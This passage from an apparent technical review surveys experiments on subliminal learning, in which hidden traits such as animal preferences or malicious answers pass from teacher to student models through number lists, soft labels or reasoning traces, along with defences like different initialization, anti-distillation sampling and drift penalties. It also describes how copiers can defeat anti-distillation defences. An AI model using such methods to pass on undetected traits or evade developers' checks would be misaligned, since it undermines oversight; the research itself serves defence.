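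4. The same weights, partly overwritten. The developer damages a copy of an existing model with noise and lets distillation repair it.

For language models, "initialization" can also mean either the random weights before pretraining or the base model's weights after it. Two Pythia models can start with identical random weights, train on the same text in a different order and become different base models. The theorem of Cloud and colleagues doesn't cover such a pair, because it requires the weights to match when the student starts learning from the teacher.

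### Where the theorem breaks down

Write φ₀ for the student's starting weights. The teacher's weights are still θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is the change that gave it the trait. If the two models are close enough for the linear approximation to hold, their outputs differ by J(Δ + θ₀ − φ₀), and the overlap between the student's first step and Δ becomes

Δ · δ = η‖JΔ‖² + η (JΔ) · J(θ₀ − φ₀)

The last term is zero when the student and teacher start from the same weights. Otherwise, it can have either sign and is often much larger than the first term. Two weights drawn independently from the same distribution typically differ by about 1.4 standard deviations. If training moved each of the teacher's weights by a tenth of a standard deviation, the gap between the two starting points would be about 14 times as long as Δ. The student's first steps would then mostly respond to this gap, which has nothing to do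 with the trait. The linear approximation also fails at such distances. Even a step along Δ might not transfer the trait, because the same change has a different effect in a different network.

Li and colleagues saw this in their digit classifier. They measured how far each update moved the student's digit logits in the direction that would improve classification. The movement was noisy but consistently positive with a shared start, and stayed near zero throughout with a different one. The student with the different start finished with 9.52% accuracy, compared with 75.16% for the shared start and 8.37% for a student with no distillation.

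### Language models that picked up nothing

Cloud and colleagues found a similar result with language models. Anthropic's summary of their work reports that transfer fails when the teacher and student have different base models. For example, *Beyond Owls* notes that a GPT-4.1 teacher's preference for owls did not transfer to a Qwen student. Anthropic treats this as evidence that the numbers are not related in meaning to the trait, since a meaningful clue about owls should affect any capable model.

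Blank and colleagues trained Qwen on numbers from OLMo, and OLMo on numbers from Qwen. The teachers preferred cats, dogs or tigers, and each student gave 5,000 answers. The Qwen student named dogs in 5.2% of answers and tigers in 2.6%, compared with 10.1% and 8.4% for its base model. The OLMo student named dogs in 13.2% of answers and tigers in 6.2%, compared with 11.9% and 11.3% for its base model. Both students named cats in less than 2% of answers.

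The researchers conclude that no trait transferred. Their results certainly rule out effects as large as those seen when teacher and student share a base model. But they compared the students with base models that had not been trained on numbers, and that training can itself lower how often a model names an animal. If a control student trained on neutral numbers would have named dogs less often than the base model did, the comparison could have missed a small amount of transfer.

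*Beyond Owls* did use a control, and tested an ability instead of a preference. A Qwen teacher that had learned to count letters answered general instructions, and a Nemotron student trained on its answers. The student counted letters correctly 9.5% of the time, against 9.3% for its control and 9.8% for the base model. The same kind of data had raised a Qwen student from 27.3% to 44.1%. Two passes of direct training brought Nemotron to 80.9%, so it could learn the task, and its failure to learn from the Qwen teacher must have come from the signal in the teacher's answers.

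### Which weights the digit classifier has to share

Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, tested which of the digit classifier's weights the teacher and student need to have in common. Their standard network turns an image into 256 hidden values. From these, one output layer, the class head, computes the ten digit logits, and another, the auxiliary head, computes the auxiliary logits that the student learns to match. They gave one part of the student at a time new random weights and repeated each test with 20 seeds.

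Fresh hidden layers weakened the transfer, but with enough auxiliary logits the student still learned to recognise digits. It also learned when it had one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher, or was a convolutional network. A fresh auxiliary head weakened the transfer much more. With a fresh class head, the student never did better than chance, however many auxiliary logits it matched.

A little algebra shows why. Let h_T and h_S be the hidden values of the teacher and the student, A the auxiliary head and C the class head. Distillation makes

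A h_S ≈ A h_T

If A has at least as many independent rows as there are hidden values, this forces h_S ≈ h_T. Then C h_S ≈ C h_T, so the student's digit logits match the teacher's even though the student never trained on them. With fewer independent rows, some directions in the hidden values are unconstrained, which is one reason more auxiliary logits help. If the student has a different C, its digit logits may differ from the teacher's even when its hidden values match exactly.

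The student also has to apply what it learned from noise to real digits. Very wide students mostly memorised the noise, and very narrow ones couldn't represent what the teacher had learned. The transfer also weakened on tasks with more classes than the digit task, even though the teacher stayed accurate.

These results offer a simpler explanation for the 9.52% that Li and colleagues measured. If their different initialization extended to the output layers, the student's digit head could not have decoded the teacher's hidden values, whatever its hidden layers had learned. Brockers and colleagues show that the hidden layers don't need a shared initialization, although Li and colleagues call it a strict prerequisite. However, Brockers and colleagues tested only small image classifiers, where an experimenter can copy the output layers from one network to the other, and language models from different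 families don't share output layers.

### Number lists between pretrained models

With enough data, a preference can pass between language-model families through lists of numbers. Feng and colleagues had a Qwen model with a preference for cats write a million number lists, about a hundred times as many as in a typical owl experiment, and trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on them. The Qwen student named the cat in 57–80% of its answers. The Llama student named it in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting was run only once, but runs on 200,000 lists, with two seeds per student, showed the same gap. In some evaluations, the Llama student had stopped answering in words. Feng and colleagues also mention that Schrodi and colleagues found some transfer between Gemma and Qwen.

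This result is consistent with the averaging argument. With a hundred times as many lists, a push one tenth as strong is as easy to detect, so Blank and colleagues might have found a little transfer if they had used far more numbers.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* contains the most systematic test. Its researchers wanted pairs of models that differed in only one respect, such as their random starting weights. They found that some published Pythia models, supposedly made with different starting weights, had the same ones, so they had to pretrain two new models.

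For most pairs of base models, the researchers fine-tuned ten teachers to prefer an animal. They trained students on 10,000 of each teacher's lists under 30 to 56 combinations of settings, and for every combination they also trained one control student on lists from the untouched base model. They counted how many students gave their teacher's preferred animal a higher probability than the highest-scoring control for that pair did. An average over all students could easily miss transfer that appears only under a minority of settings.

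Some students would pass this test by luck. To find out how many, the researchers randomly chose one of the eleven students trained under each combination of settings, labeled it the control, and repeated the count. They did this shuffle 20,000 times. When the Pythia models differed in both random weights and data order, 5,010 of 26,879 students beat every control. In 95% of the shuffles, no more than 586 did.

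| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain of those students (points) | Largest gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same base model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same random weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different random weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same base model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
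| OLMo, different random weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia with 160M and 410M parameters | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

The counts in every row are far above what chance would produce, so number lists can transmit a preference without shared random weights or a shared architecture. But the test shows only that transfer happens in at least some of the many settings tried. The medians cover only the students that passed, and four in five students in the fourth row did not. The small gains aren't trivial, because the untrained 160M models gave these animals a probability of only 0.11% to 1.24%. A gain of 0.8 percentage points can multiply that probability several times.

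The 0.8 also depends on which animals the sweep contained. For dogs alone, the median was 5.6 points when both things differed and 3.3 when only the random weights did. The pooled figures reverse this order because cats, lions and pigs, which gained little, make up a larger share of the fourth row. When the researchers averaged over all students instead, mean gain did not differ significantly between the two conditions. For lions with only the random weights changed, the count was no higher than chance could explain.

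Starting the student from different weights also reduces transfer when the comparison includes the failed students. For dogs, students with the teacher's base model gained 45 points more on average than students that shared neither random weights nor data order. Sharing the random weights but not the data order added about 7 points. In OLMo, sharing the random weights did not detectably increase transfer once the training text differed.

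### What long training did to the students

Many of the largest gains between Pythia models came from students trained for a very long time. When the teacher and student shared a base model, the preference for dogs peaked after 3 to 10 passes over the number lists and then declined. When they were different Pythia models, the preference was still rising when the experiment stopped after 20 passes. By then the students had become worse at ordinary text. Their controls also got worse but didn't acquire the preference, so the damage came from the long training on numbers.

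No developer would want a student in that condition. A developer who stops training earlier should see less transfer between different models, although the researchers could already detect it after much shorter training. Transfer also doesn't require a damaged student. The OLMo students stayed almost as good at ordinary text, and the preference still transferred between OLMo models with different random weights and training text.

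A comparison at a single stopping point can mislead because the curves rise and fall at different times. In 72 comparisons, the researchers gave lists from the same Pythia teachers to students with the teacher's base and to students with another base. In 70 of them, the student that shared the teacher's base had the stronger preference at every stage. In the other two, that student led at first, but its preference faded and the student with the other base overtook it.

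### When the student sees probabilities

With soft labels, starting the student from different weights gave much less protection. These experiments used much the same setup as the truncation tests on Pythia, but without truncating the teacher's probabilities. One test used ten versions of Pythia-160M that differed in their random weights or data order. Each version served as a teacher for every other version, with preferences for bears and for lions. Every student developed a stronger preference than its control, and students that shared the teacher's base model did not consistently develop stronger preferences than those that didn't.

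A separate test paired models of different sizes and families, including Pythia with an OLMo model from the chipmaker AMD, and Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. The preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of the 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the student's preference increased more than it did with a teacher built on the student's own base model. The difference was about 30 points when AMD's model taught Pythia models with 410 million or 1 billion parameters. A stronger preference in the teacher explains only part of this, because in five of the 13 pairs the teacher with a different base preferred bears less than the same-base teacher did.

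All four failures had the same student, Pythia-160M, with teachers of a billion parameters or more. As a teacher, Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters about as well as to itself. The failures may therefore have more to do with Pythia-160M being the student than with how different the models were. In the number-list experiments, too, swapping the teacher and student often changed how strongly traits transferred. Finding no transfer from model A to model B therefore doesn't show that B's traits won't transfer to A.

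### Numbers, words and probabilities

The two sets of experiments differed in more than the labels, so the labels alone may not explain why traits transferred between different models with soft labels but not with hard ones. The hard-label students received only numbers, while the soft-label students received the teacher's probabilities for words, including "bear" and the names of other animals, even though no animal appeared in the text.

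The algebra of the digit classifier suggests why this matters. A language model has one output layer, with a row w_i for each token, so the rows for numbers act like the auxiliary head and the row for "owl" like the class head. Suppose the student's rows are a rotated copy of the teacher's, w′_i = R w_i. The student's logit for token i is then

w′_i · h′ = w_i · (Rᵀh′)

If the student matches the teacher's logits on enough tokens, Rᵀh′ must equal h, so the logit for "owl" matches too. The two models can have entirely different weights as long as their tokens are arranged the same way relative to one another.

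Real models satisfy this only partly. Models trained on similar text arrange related words in similar ways, which is how Madl's brand preference transferred to an independently pretrained student. But they need not place "owl" at the same slight angle to "412". A trait should therefore transfer easily when the student trains on words related to it, and poorly when it trains only on tokens that one model's weights happen to link to the trait. This is an inference, but it fits most of the results. It would also explain why removing the animal names from the soft labels almost stopped transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, but not between copies of Pythia-160M.

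Label type probably still matters, because probabilities contain no sampling error and a weak connection takes many samples to detect. Teaching a student from another family with probabilities for number tokens alone would separate the two explanations, but none of these experiments did that.

Sampled text can transmit traits even though it hides the probabilities. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* cites Draganov and colleagues and Aden-Ali and colleagues, who transferred preferences across model families through filtered ordinary text. A different base model is therefore a good barrier against the owl experiment, but a much weaker one against transfer through the material that companies distil.

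### Overwriting part of the weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used random and partly random starting weights for a related purpose, to remove dangerous abilities from a model. Ordinary unlearning methods train a model to stop showing an ability, but a few steps of fine-tuning usually bring it back. Lee and colleagues trained a small model on English and Korean, then suppressed its Korean. The Korean returned quickly when an attacker fine-tuned the model on Korean for 500 steps. When they first distilled the suppressed model into a student with random weights, the student relearned Korean much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen any. They found a similar pattern when they suppressed multiplication and division in a model but kept its addition and subtraction.

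The fresh weights were essential. The researchers also trained the original bilingual model to imitate a model that had never seen Korean, until their outputs were almost identical. The bilingual model still relearned Korean quickly, because its weights had kept an ability that no longer showed in its outputs.

A fully random student is expensive, so Lee and colleagues looked for a compromise. They take the suppressed model's weights and compute

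θ_student = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

where N is a set of random starting weights, α controls how much of the old model they erase and β the size of the noise. They then distil the suppressed model into this damaged copy until it has recovered at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the abilities they want to keep, or has gone through the pretraining data once. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a random draw of −0.3 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × (−0.3) = 0.182. Most of the damage comes from shrinking the weight, and the method can also work with no noise at all.

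Larger values of α made the student more resistant to relearning but required more training. At the strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% as much compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. On Gemma-2-2B, a more realistic model, the researchers used a mild α of 0.25 to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. The student became harder to retrain, but scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. They suspect they trained it too little, since distillation used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

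This result probably doesn't extend to hidden traits that the developer hasn't suppressed. Suppressed Korean stays out of the student because the student can copy the teacher's outputs without knowing Korean. A hidden trait does shift the teacher's outputs, however slightly, which is how it reaches a student. The better the new student imitates the teacher, the more of the trait it is likely to copy. Lee and colleagues' approach could help with a trait that the developer has already found and suppressed, but it offers no obvious protection against one that nobody suspects.

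Partly overwriting the weights is also a flawed barrier because Lee and colleagues damage a copy of the teacher itself. If the teacher's weights are θ₀ + Δ, the student's starting weights include (1 − α)(θ₀ + Δ), so at α = 0.6 they already contain 40% of the change that created the trait. A developer worried about hidden traits would do better to damage a clean base model, though even that might not count as a different start. If the random draws are about as large as the original weights, the example settings leave the student's weights with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 to the originals. Raising α to 0.8 lowers the similarity only to 0.93, while β = 1 with α = 0.6 would lower it to about 0.55.

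None of this has been tested directly. In the experiment from *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, noise strengthened transfer, but the teacher and student had the same noise. Nobody appears to have damaged only the student and then measured whether a hidden trait transferred.

### The price of a fresh start

A student that starts from random weights has to repeat its pretraining. Lee and colleagues trained theirs for as many update steps as the original model had needed. For the bilingual model, which has only 100 million parameters, that meant a pretraining run of about 2 billion tokens. Training for ten passes over 10,000 number lists of 40 tokens each takes 4 million tokens, which is 500 times fewer. Matching the amount of data in Gemma-2-2B's original pretraining would have taken about 6,700 times the data that the researchers used.

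Distillation also takes more compute than ordinary pretraining, because the teacher has to process every token as well. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and running a finished model takes two. A teacher of the same size therefore adds a third to the compute needed to train the student. A teacher ten times larger brings the total to more than four times what pretraining the student alone would take.

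That much data may also transfer the trait that the different starting weights were meant to block. Two billion tokens are 5,000 times as many as the 400,000 in those 10,000 number lists, so by the averaging argument a shift about 71 times smaller would be just as detectable. The text would also cover animals, medicine and everything else a trait might affect. A student with random weights may not pick up the trait at first. With soft labels, Pythia students that started from step 2,000 of their pretraining picked up almost none of a mature teacher's preference for bears. But students could acquire it by step 4,000, less than 3% of the way through the 143,000 steps of pretraining. A student that learned from the teacher throughout its pretraining could therefore probably pick up the trait during nearly all of it.

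Pretraining the student on human text first, from another seed, avoids this exposure. It still requires a second pretraining run, and the results for Pythia suggest that it would greatly weaken transfer through number lists but might do little against soft labels. Companies that distil a large model into a smaller one often start the student from different weights already, since networks with different layer sizes can't simply share all their weights. This takes no extra work, but these companies may also train the student on the teacher's probabilities, the signal through which traits transferred most easily.

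Borrowing a base model from another family is by far the cheapest option, because someone else has paid for its pretraining. Skills visible in the teacher's answers should survive the change, since any capable student can learn them from the text. None of the cross-family experiments measured a useful skill alongside the hidden trait, so the size of this advantage is unknown. The developer also has to accept the new model's weaknesses. Before training, Nemotron counted letters correctly 9.8% of the time and Qwen 27.3%. If the tokenizers differ, soft labels work directly only for tokens that both vocabularies share.

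A base model borrowed from another company may also be less independent of the teacher than it looks. Brockers and colleagues point out that Cloud and colleagues achieved transfer between different architectures after first training the student to imitate the teacher. Many developers train their models on text from the same few popular chatbots, so the borrowed model may already have imitated the teacher to some extent, and its new owner usually has no way to check.

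## Anti-distillation methods and whether they stop traits

Companies have their own reasons to interfere when other developers distill their chatbots. A reasoning model writes out a long solution, called a reasoning trace, before it answers, and a competitor can train on these traces for a fraction of what the original model cost. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) cites a September 2026 advisory in which US security agencies describe industrial-scale distillation by Chinese companies. Distilled models also often don't inherit the original's resistance to producing harmful content, as Savani and colleagues note.

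Many providers now show only a summary of a model's reasoning trace, so their own customers cannot see the full trace either. Anti-distillation methods instead try to release a trace that people can still use but that teaches a student model little.

Anti-distillation succeeds when the student's accuracy drops, but a barrier against hidden traits should preserve that accuracy, because the student's developer wants the teacher's skill without the trait. A company copying a rival will try to undo the protection, while a developer worried about traits will cooperate with it. Prasanna and colleagues aim to block traits while keeping skill, and they plot each student's maths accuracy against its animal preference. Papers on anti-distillation instead plot the student's accuracy against the teacher's.

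### Antidistillation sampling

Savani and colleagues change which tokens the teacher picks. The provider doesn't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a stand-in called the proxy student. In their experiments, the teacher was a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, the proxy was a Qwen model with 3 billion, and the student trained on the traces was a Llama model about the same size as the proxy.

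The provider first chooses a loss ℓ that measures how badly the proxy performs a skill, such as solving maths problems. Suppose the proxy takes one small training step on token i, to which it gave probability p_i. To a first approximation, ℓ changes by the learning rate times

Δ_i = ∇ℓ · ∇log p_i

If Δ_i is positive, learning this token makes the proxy worse at maths. The teacher then samples its next token with probability proportional to

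exp( (log q_i) / T + λΔ_i )

where q_i is the teacher's original probability, T is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the earlier example, the logits were 2, 1 and 0. If learning the first token would help the proxy and learning the third would harm it, λΔ might be −0.5, 0 and +1. The probabilities would then change from 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% to 45.2%, 27.4% and 27.4%. If the provider doubled λ, the third token would become the most likely, at 57.6%. A stronger penalty therefore harms the student more but also makes the teacher produce more tokens that would normally be unlikely.

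Savani and colleagues compute ∇ℓ only once, because computing a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary would take far too long. They then copy the proxy and move the copy's weights slightly in the direction of ∇ℓ, which makes the copy slightly worse at maths. The difference between the two models' log-probabilities for a token, divided by the size of the move, is approximately Δ_i. This takes two extra model runs per token, one for the proxy and one for its copy.

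When distillation left the student worse than before, the teacher still solved about 70% of the problems with this penalty, compared with about 20% with random noise. The proxy and the student came from different model families, so the provider doesn't need to know exactly which model the copier will train.

### Training the distortion into the teacher

*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* avoids running a proxy alongside the teacher. Its researchers freeze the teacher and train a small network A, the adapter, which reads the teacher's last hidden state h and corrects its logits:

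z̃ = W h + δ A(h)

W is the teacher's output layer, and δ sets the strength, from 0 to 1. During training, a proxy student takes a temporary step that makes it worse at imitating the traces. The adapter learns to move the teacher's probabilities towards those of the worsened proxy. Other terms in the loss keep the text close to what the teacher would normally write.

The researchers compared both methods on GSM8K, using the same teacher and student models as Savani and colleagues. Before distillation, the student solved 43.5% of the problems. The table gives averages over three runs, and GPT-4o mini scored fluency.

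| Method | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Fluency of the traces (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 89.4% | 57.5% | 97 |
| Antidistillation sampling, weak | 89.2% | 60.5% | 96 |
| Antidistillation sampling, medium | 79.1% | 50.8% | 65 |
| Antidistillation sampling, strong | 66.3% | 40.4% | 37 |
| Logit adapter, weak | 89.4% | 56.1% | 98 |
| Logit adapter, medium | 79.9% | 47.7% | 88 |
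| Logit adapter, strong | 68.2% | 39.2% | 79 |

At the weak settings, which didn't reduce the teacher's accuracy, students learned about as much as they did from ordinary sampling. With either method, removing the whole benefit of distillation lowered the teacher's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. On MMLU, even the strongest settings removed only part of the benefit. The student started at 25.6% and reached 43.6% with antidistillation sampling and 47.0% with the adapter, compared with about 51% with ordinary sampling.

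The methods differ more in the time and memory they need. Antidistillation sampling raised the time for a batch of answers from 25.8 to 89.2 seconds and nearly doubled peak memory use. The adapter took 31.5 seconds and used almost no extra memory.

*DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced defensive output generation, which retrains only the teacher's output layer. The training rewards correct final answers. It also rewards probabilities in the preceding reasoning that differ from those of several proxy students. Since the change is in the weights, developers can also use it on models they release for download. Li and colleagues report that the teacher kept or improved its accuracy while its students' accuracy collapsed.

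The logit adapters worked much less well when their developers reproduced the method. Some versions of the teacher fell to about 31% accuracy. The usable versions reached 83–87%, but their students still reached 55–57%, about the same as with ordinary sampling.

### Rewriting the finished trace

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes PART, a method that edits the teacher's reasoning traces without changing the teacher itself. PART removes remarks such as "Hmm" and "Wait" and moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the reasoning that supports it. People often read arguments in that order, such as a lemma followed by its proof, but a language model that has to write the conclusion first can't use the reasoning to work it out.

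The remarks matter because students find them hard to predict. If a student gives the correct next token probability p_y, the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the logits is

Σ_i p_i² + 1 − 2p_y

With only two possible tokens, a correct token that the student gave a 10% probability produces a gradient nine times as large as one it gave 90%. Words like "Hmm" therefore strongly influence training, although they add little to the argument.

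A 1.5-billion-parameter model rewrites the traces, which adds about 4% to the computation. On maths, coding and science tests, students trained on rewritten traces scored on average 6 to 12 points lower than students trained on the originals. A 32-billion-parameter student's score on a difficult maths competition fell from 54.2% to 46.9%. Using more rewritten traces didn't easily make up the difference, since students trained on many of them still did worse than students trained on fewer originals.

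Rewriting the traces appears to make little difference to users. The final answers don't change, and in a survey of 31 people, most judged the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals. But someone copying the model can recognise the rewriting, because words typical of self-talk drop from 2.9% of the text to 0.4%.

### Damage that readers can see

Antidistillation sampling can produce strange text. Savani and colleagues published a trace in which the teacher, asked about a painter's sales, repeats the word "fiber", declines to help with sales calculations, and then solves the problem correctly. Researchers who check only the final answer would count this trace as a success, but it would confuse a customer who wanted to follow the reasoning.

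Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, found that about 59% of the average trace from antidistillation sampling had no meaningful content. They also criticised defensive output generation for producing traces that change topic abruptly or repeat themselves in different words. On GSM8K, their weakest setting for antidistillation sampling cut the teacher's accuracy from 88.9% to 38.6%, a much larger drop than in the table above, so the damage depends heavily on the settings.

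Reasoning can also be wrong in less obvious ways. The logit adapter paper reports a manual check of 50 traces from each method, at a teacher accuracy of about 79%. Only 36 traces from the adapter and 31 from antidistillation sampling were correct at every step, complete and consistent with their final answer. The difference between the methods could be due to chance, but traces from both would often mislead someone who used them to check the answer.

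Visible damage to the traces also weakens the protection, because a copier can discard suspicious traces or request new ones. In one run with the adapter at its strongest setting, discarding the 20% of traces that were least probable under a language model raised the student's accuracy from 34.2% to 44.6%, slightly above its accuracy before distillation.

Hartman and colleagues propose removing whole sentences from finished traces instead, starting with those that express doubt, state plans or check the model's own work. This doesn't affect the teacher's final answers, but readers lose information. On the MATH benchmark, a language-model judge's rating of the traces fell from 4.62 to 4.34 when the researchers removed up to five sentences, and to 2.56 when they removed up to thirty. The shortened traces were also easier to distinguish from normal ones than traces from antidistillation sampling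 were, based on a standard measure of how surprising the text is.

### After reinforcement learning

Most tests of these defences measure the student immediately after distillation. Someone serious about copying a model would probably then train the student with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many problems and training strengthens the kinds of answers that turn out to be correct. Javaheri and colleagues included this step when they tested antidistillation sampling on a Qwen student with half a billion parameters. Their low, mild and high settings reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% relative to its original value. The table gives the student's average accuracy on three maths benchmarks.

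| What the student trained on | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No traces | 24.3% | 40.3% |
| Normal traces | 38.0% | 40.6% |
| Traces altered at the low setting | 34.9% | 40.8% |
| Traces altered at the mild setting | 30.7% | 41.3% |
| Traces altered at the high setting | 13.1% | 34.3% |

Reinforcement learning removed the disadvantage of the low and mild settings. But it also raised the student without traces to almost the same level, so by these averages the normal traces had brought little lasting benefit for a defence to prevent. The harder Minerva problems provide better evidence. On these, the student without traces reached 36.9%, while students with normal, low-setting and mild-setting traces all reached about 39%, so the altered traces were still about as useful to a copier as normal ones.

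The protection sometimes survives reinforcement learning. When Javaheri and colleagues used a Llama student with 3 billion parameters, the student trained on normal traces reached 27.9% after reinforcement learning, compared with 22.3% at the low setting and 21.4% at the mild one. Both students trained on altered traces did worse than one trained without traces, which reached 24.3%. The researchers suggest that the penalty may simply have made the teacher worse.

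### What the methods would do to a hidden trait

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have measured whether any of these methods stops a hidden trait from transferring. Researchers have tested the methods on skills such as maths, coding and general knowledge, so the effects on traits described below are inferences.

PART would probably leave much of a trait's signal in place because it changes little of the text. Ding and colleagues found a close match in the rewritten traces for 91% of the original passages. Evidence on full paraphrasing is mixed. Hadley and Gultepe found that it destroyed the signal, but it was not one of the two methods that Prasanna and colleagues found effective.

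The logit adapter has a similar limitation. If a trait changes the teacher's hidden state by Δh, it still shifts the logits by WΔh. The adapter adds its own correction, but there is no reason to expect that correction to cancel the shift.

For antidistillation sampling, the effect can be estimated. Let ℓ_trait be a loss that is low when the student has the trait, and let D_i = ∇ℓ_trait · ∇log p_i. Learning a token with a negative D_i then strengthens the trait. If λ is small and the proxy resembles the student, the penalty changes the expected effect of one training step on ℓ_trait by the learning rate times

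λ Cov(Δ, D)

with the covariance taken over the teacher's next-token probabilities. If the tokens that harm maths are no more likely than others to strengthen or weaken the trait, the covariance is close to zero. The student would then learn less maths but still pick up the trait, which is the opposite of what a developer worried about traits wants.

The result on reinforcement learning may not apply to traits either. Training that rewards correct maths answers can repair damaged maths skills, but there is no obvious reason it would restore a preference for owls that a defence has removed, or remove one that the defence missed.

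### Aiming the penalty at a known trait

Savani and colleagues note that a provider can choose ℓ to measure almost any ability it wants to influence. In principle, it could measure a trait instead. For an owl preference, ℓ_trait could be the proxy's loss on the answer "owl" when asked for its favourite animal. Δ then equals D, and the change becomes

λ Cov(D, D) = λ Var(D) ≥ 0

A variance is never negative, so under this approximation the penalty never promotes the trait, and it counteracts the trait wherever the choice of token affects it.

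In the three-token example, the trait raised the second logit from 1 to 1.1. If only the second token strengthens the trait, a penalty of λD = −0.1 would return its probability from 26.4% to the original 24.5%. A penalty of −0.3 would reduce it to 21.0%, which could teach the student to avoid owls. The provider would need a control student to find the right strength. But the correction only has to be about as large as the trait's shift, so it should reduce the teacher's accuracy much less than trying to stop the student from learning a whole skill would.

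Long and Paulo's masking experiment provides some support, since masking the numbers that push a model towards "elephant" almost eliminated that answer. They changed the training loss instead of how a teacher sampled its numbers, but the principle is similar. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* also reduces transfer by targeting a known trait, but does so during the student's training.

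Choosing the proxy would take more care than it does for maths. A correct solution can teach maths to students from many model families, but the numbers that strengthen an owl preference differ from model to model. The best proxy would probably be the teacher's own base model, because students that share it are most at risk. Even then, the estimates could become outdated as the student's weights change, which Long and Paulo's weaker results with early scores suggest.

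The loss would also have to cover closely related traits, because a penalty aimed only at "emerald" could miss the shift towards "green" that Zhao and Zhong found.

### Why an unknown trait defeats the plan

Without a named trait, the provider has no ℓ_trait, so it can't compute the penalty. It could add a penalty for each trait it suspects, but by the covariance formula, a penalty against the owl trait does almost nothing to an unrelated one. Guessing a direction in the weights wouldn't help either, because two random directions among the 20 million weights of a typical adapter have a cosine similarity of only about 0.0002.

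The provider could instead penalise everything that distinguishes the teacher from its base model, since that difference must include any unknown trait acquired in fine-tuning. But it also includes the skills that make the teacher worth copying, so removing all of it would keep the student from learning those skills too, as anti-distillation methods are meant to do.

A provider would therefore have to find the trait first. Egan and colleagues designed their method to both find traits and prevent their transfer, and the direction it finds could also supply the gradient that the sampling penalty needs. They have tested it only on Qwen2.5-7B with rank-8 adapters. For preferences that pass through the output vocabulary, Madl reports a detector that was almost always right in the tested setting and a way to repair the student. Madl considers conditional behaviours in the inner weights the main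 remaining risk. If neither method detected such a behaviour, the provider could not target it with the penalty.

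## Limiting the student's drift, as a yardstick for cost

A student's developer can also limit how far training moves the student from its base model. DP-SGD does this crudely by clipping gradients, but researchers have designed other limits specifically for hidden traits. Their results show how much capability a student must lose under such a defence, and so provide a standard for judging noise and truncation.

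### Reading a trade-off curve

Most defences have a strength setting. Training one student at each setting and plotting the strength of its trait against its capability gives a curve for each defence. The best defences have curves that come closest to the corner with no trait and full capability.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* contains the numbers for such a curve. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on number lists from a teacher with a malicious system prompt, and added a KL-divergence penalty for departing from the base model's probabilities.

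| Strength of the penalty | Malicious answers | Accuracy on the number lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.55% | 99.87% |
| 0.5 | 26.29% | 99.16% |
| 1 | 20.06% | 96.36% |
| 1.5 | 13.58% | 93.38% |
| 2 | 9.87% | 91.11% |
| 5 | 3.57% | 87.55% |

The first step down the table removes 4.6 points of malicious answers for each point of accuracy lost, while the last step removes only 1.8. A better defence would leave fewer malicious answers at the same accuracy. Accuracy here means reproducing the teacher's numbers, which is not a useful skill, so the table is better as an illustration of the method than as a measure of how much useful ability a defence would remove.

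Converting both axes to shares makes different experiments easier to compare. For the trait, this is the share of transfer that remains, as described earlier. For the skill, it is

skill kept = (score with defence − base model) / (score without defence − base model)

A defence is selective only if it keeps a clearly smaller share of the trait than of the skill. If it keeps half of each, it has only slowed the student's learning, and the developer could have got much the same result by training for less time.

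Even that test can be too easy to pass. If a student learns the skill early and the trait late, stopping early will also look selective. A stricter test would train undefended students for fewer steps, or at lower learning rates, and check whether the defence does better.

The DP-SGD students in Lu and colleagues' work kept about a third of their maths gain, so to meet this standard they would have to keep much less than a third of a trait. Nobody measured whether they did. In the Pythia models, truncating to between 5 and 30 tokens worsened results on both axes.

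### A penalty that fades

Yanagisawa and colleagues call their method liminal training. It penalises the student for departing from its base model, most strongly at the beginning. The loss is

L = L_CE + λ(t) × T² Σ_k D_KL(q_base,k ‖ q_student,k)

L_CE is the ordinary loss on the teacher's text. The sum runs over every token position k in the answers and compares the two models' probabilities at temperature T = 2. The factor T² stops the higher temperature from shrinking the gradients.

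The weight λ depends on training progress t, which runs from 0 to 1. For E passes over the data, it is

λ(t) = λ₀ for t ≤ 1/E

λ(t) = λ₀ (1 − t) / (1 − 1/E) afterwards

The researchers used λ₀ = 1 and three passes, so the weight stays at 1 during the first pass, falls to 0.5 by the end of the second and reaches zero at the end of the third. Each step needs an extra run of the base model. With low-rank adapters, the developer can run the base model by switching the adapter off, without storing a second model.

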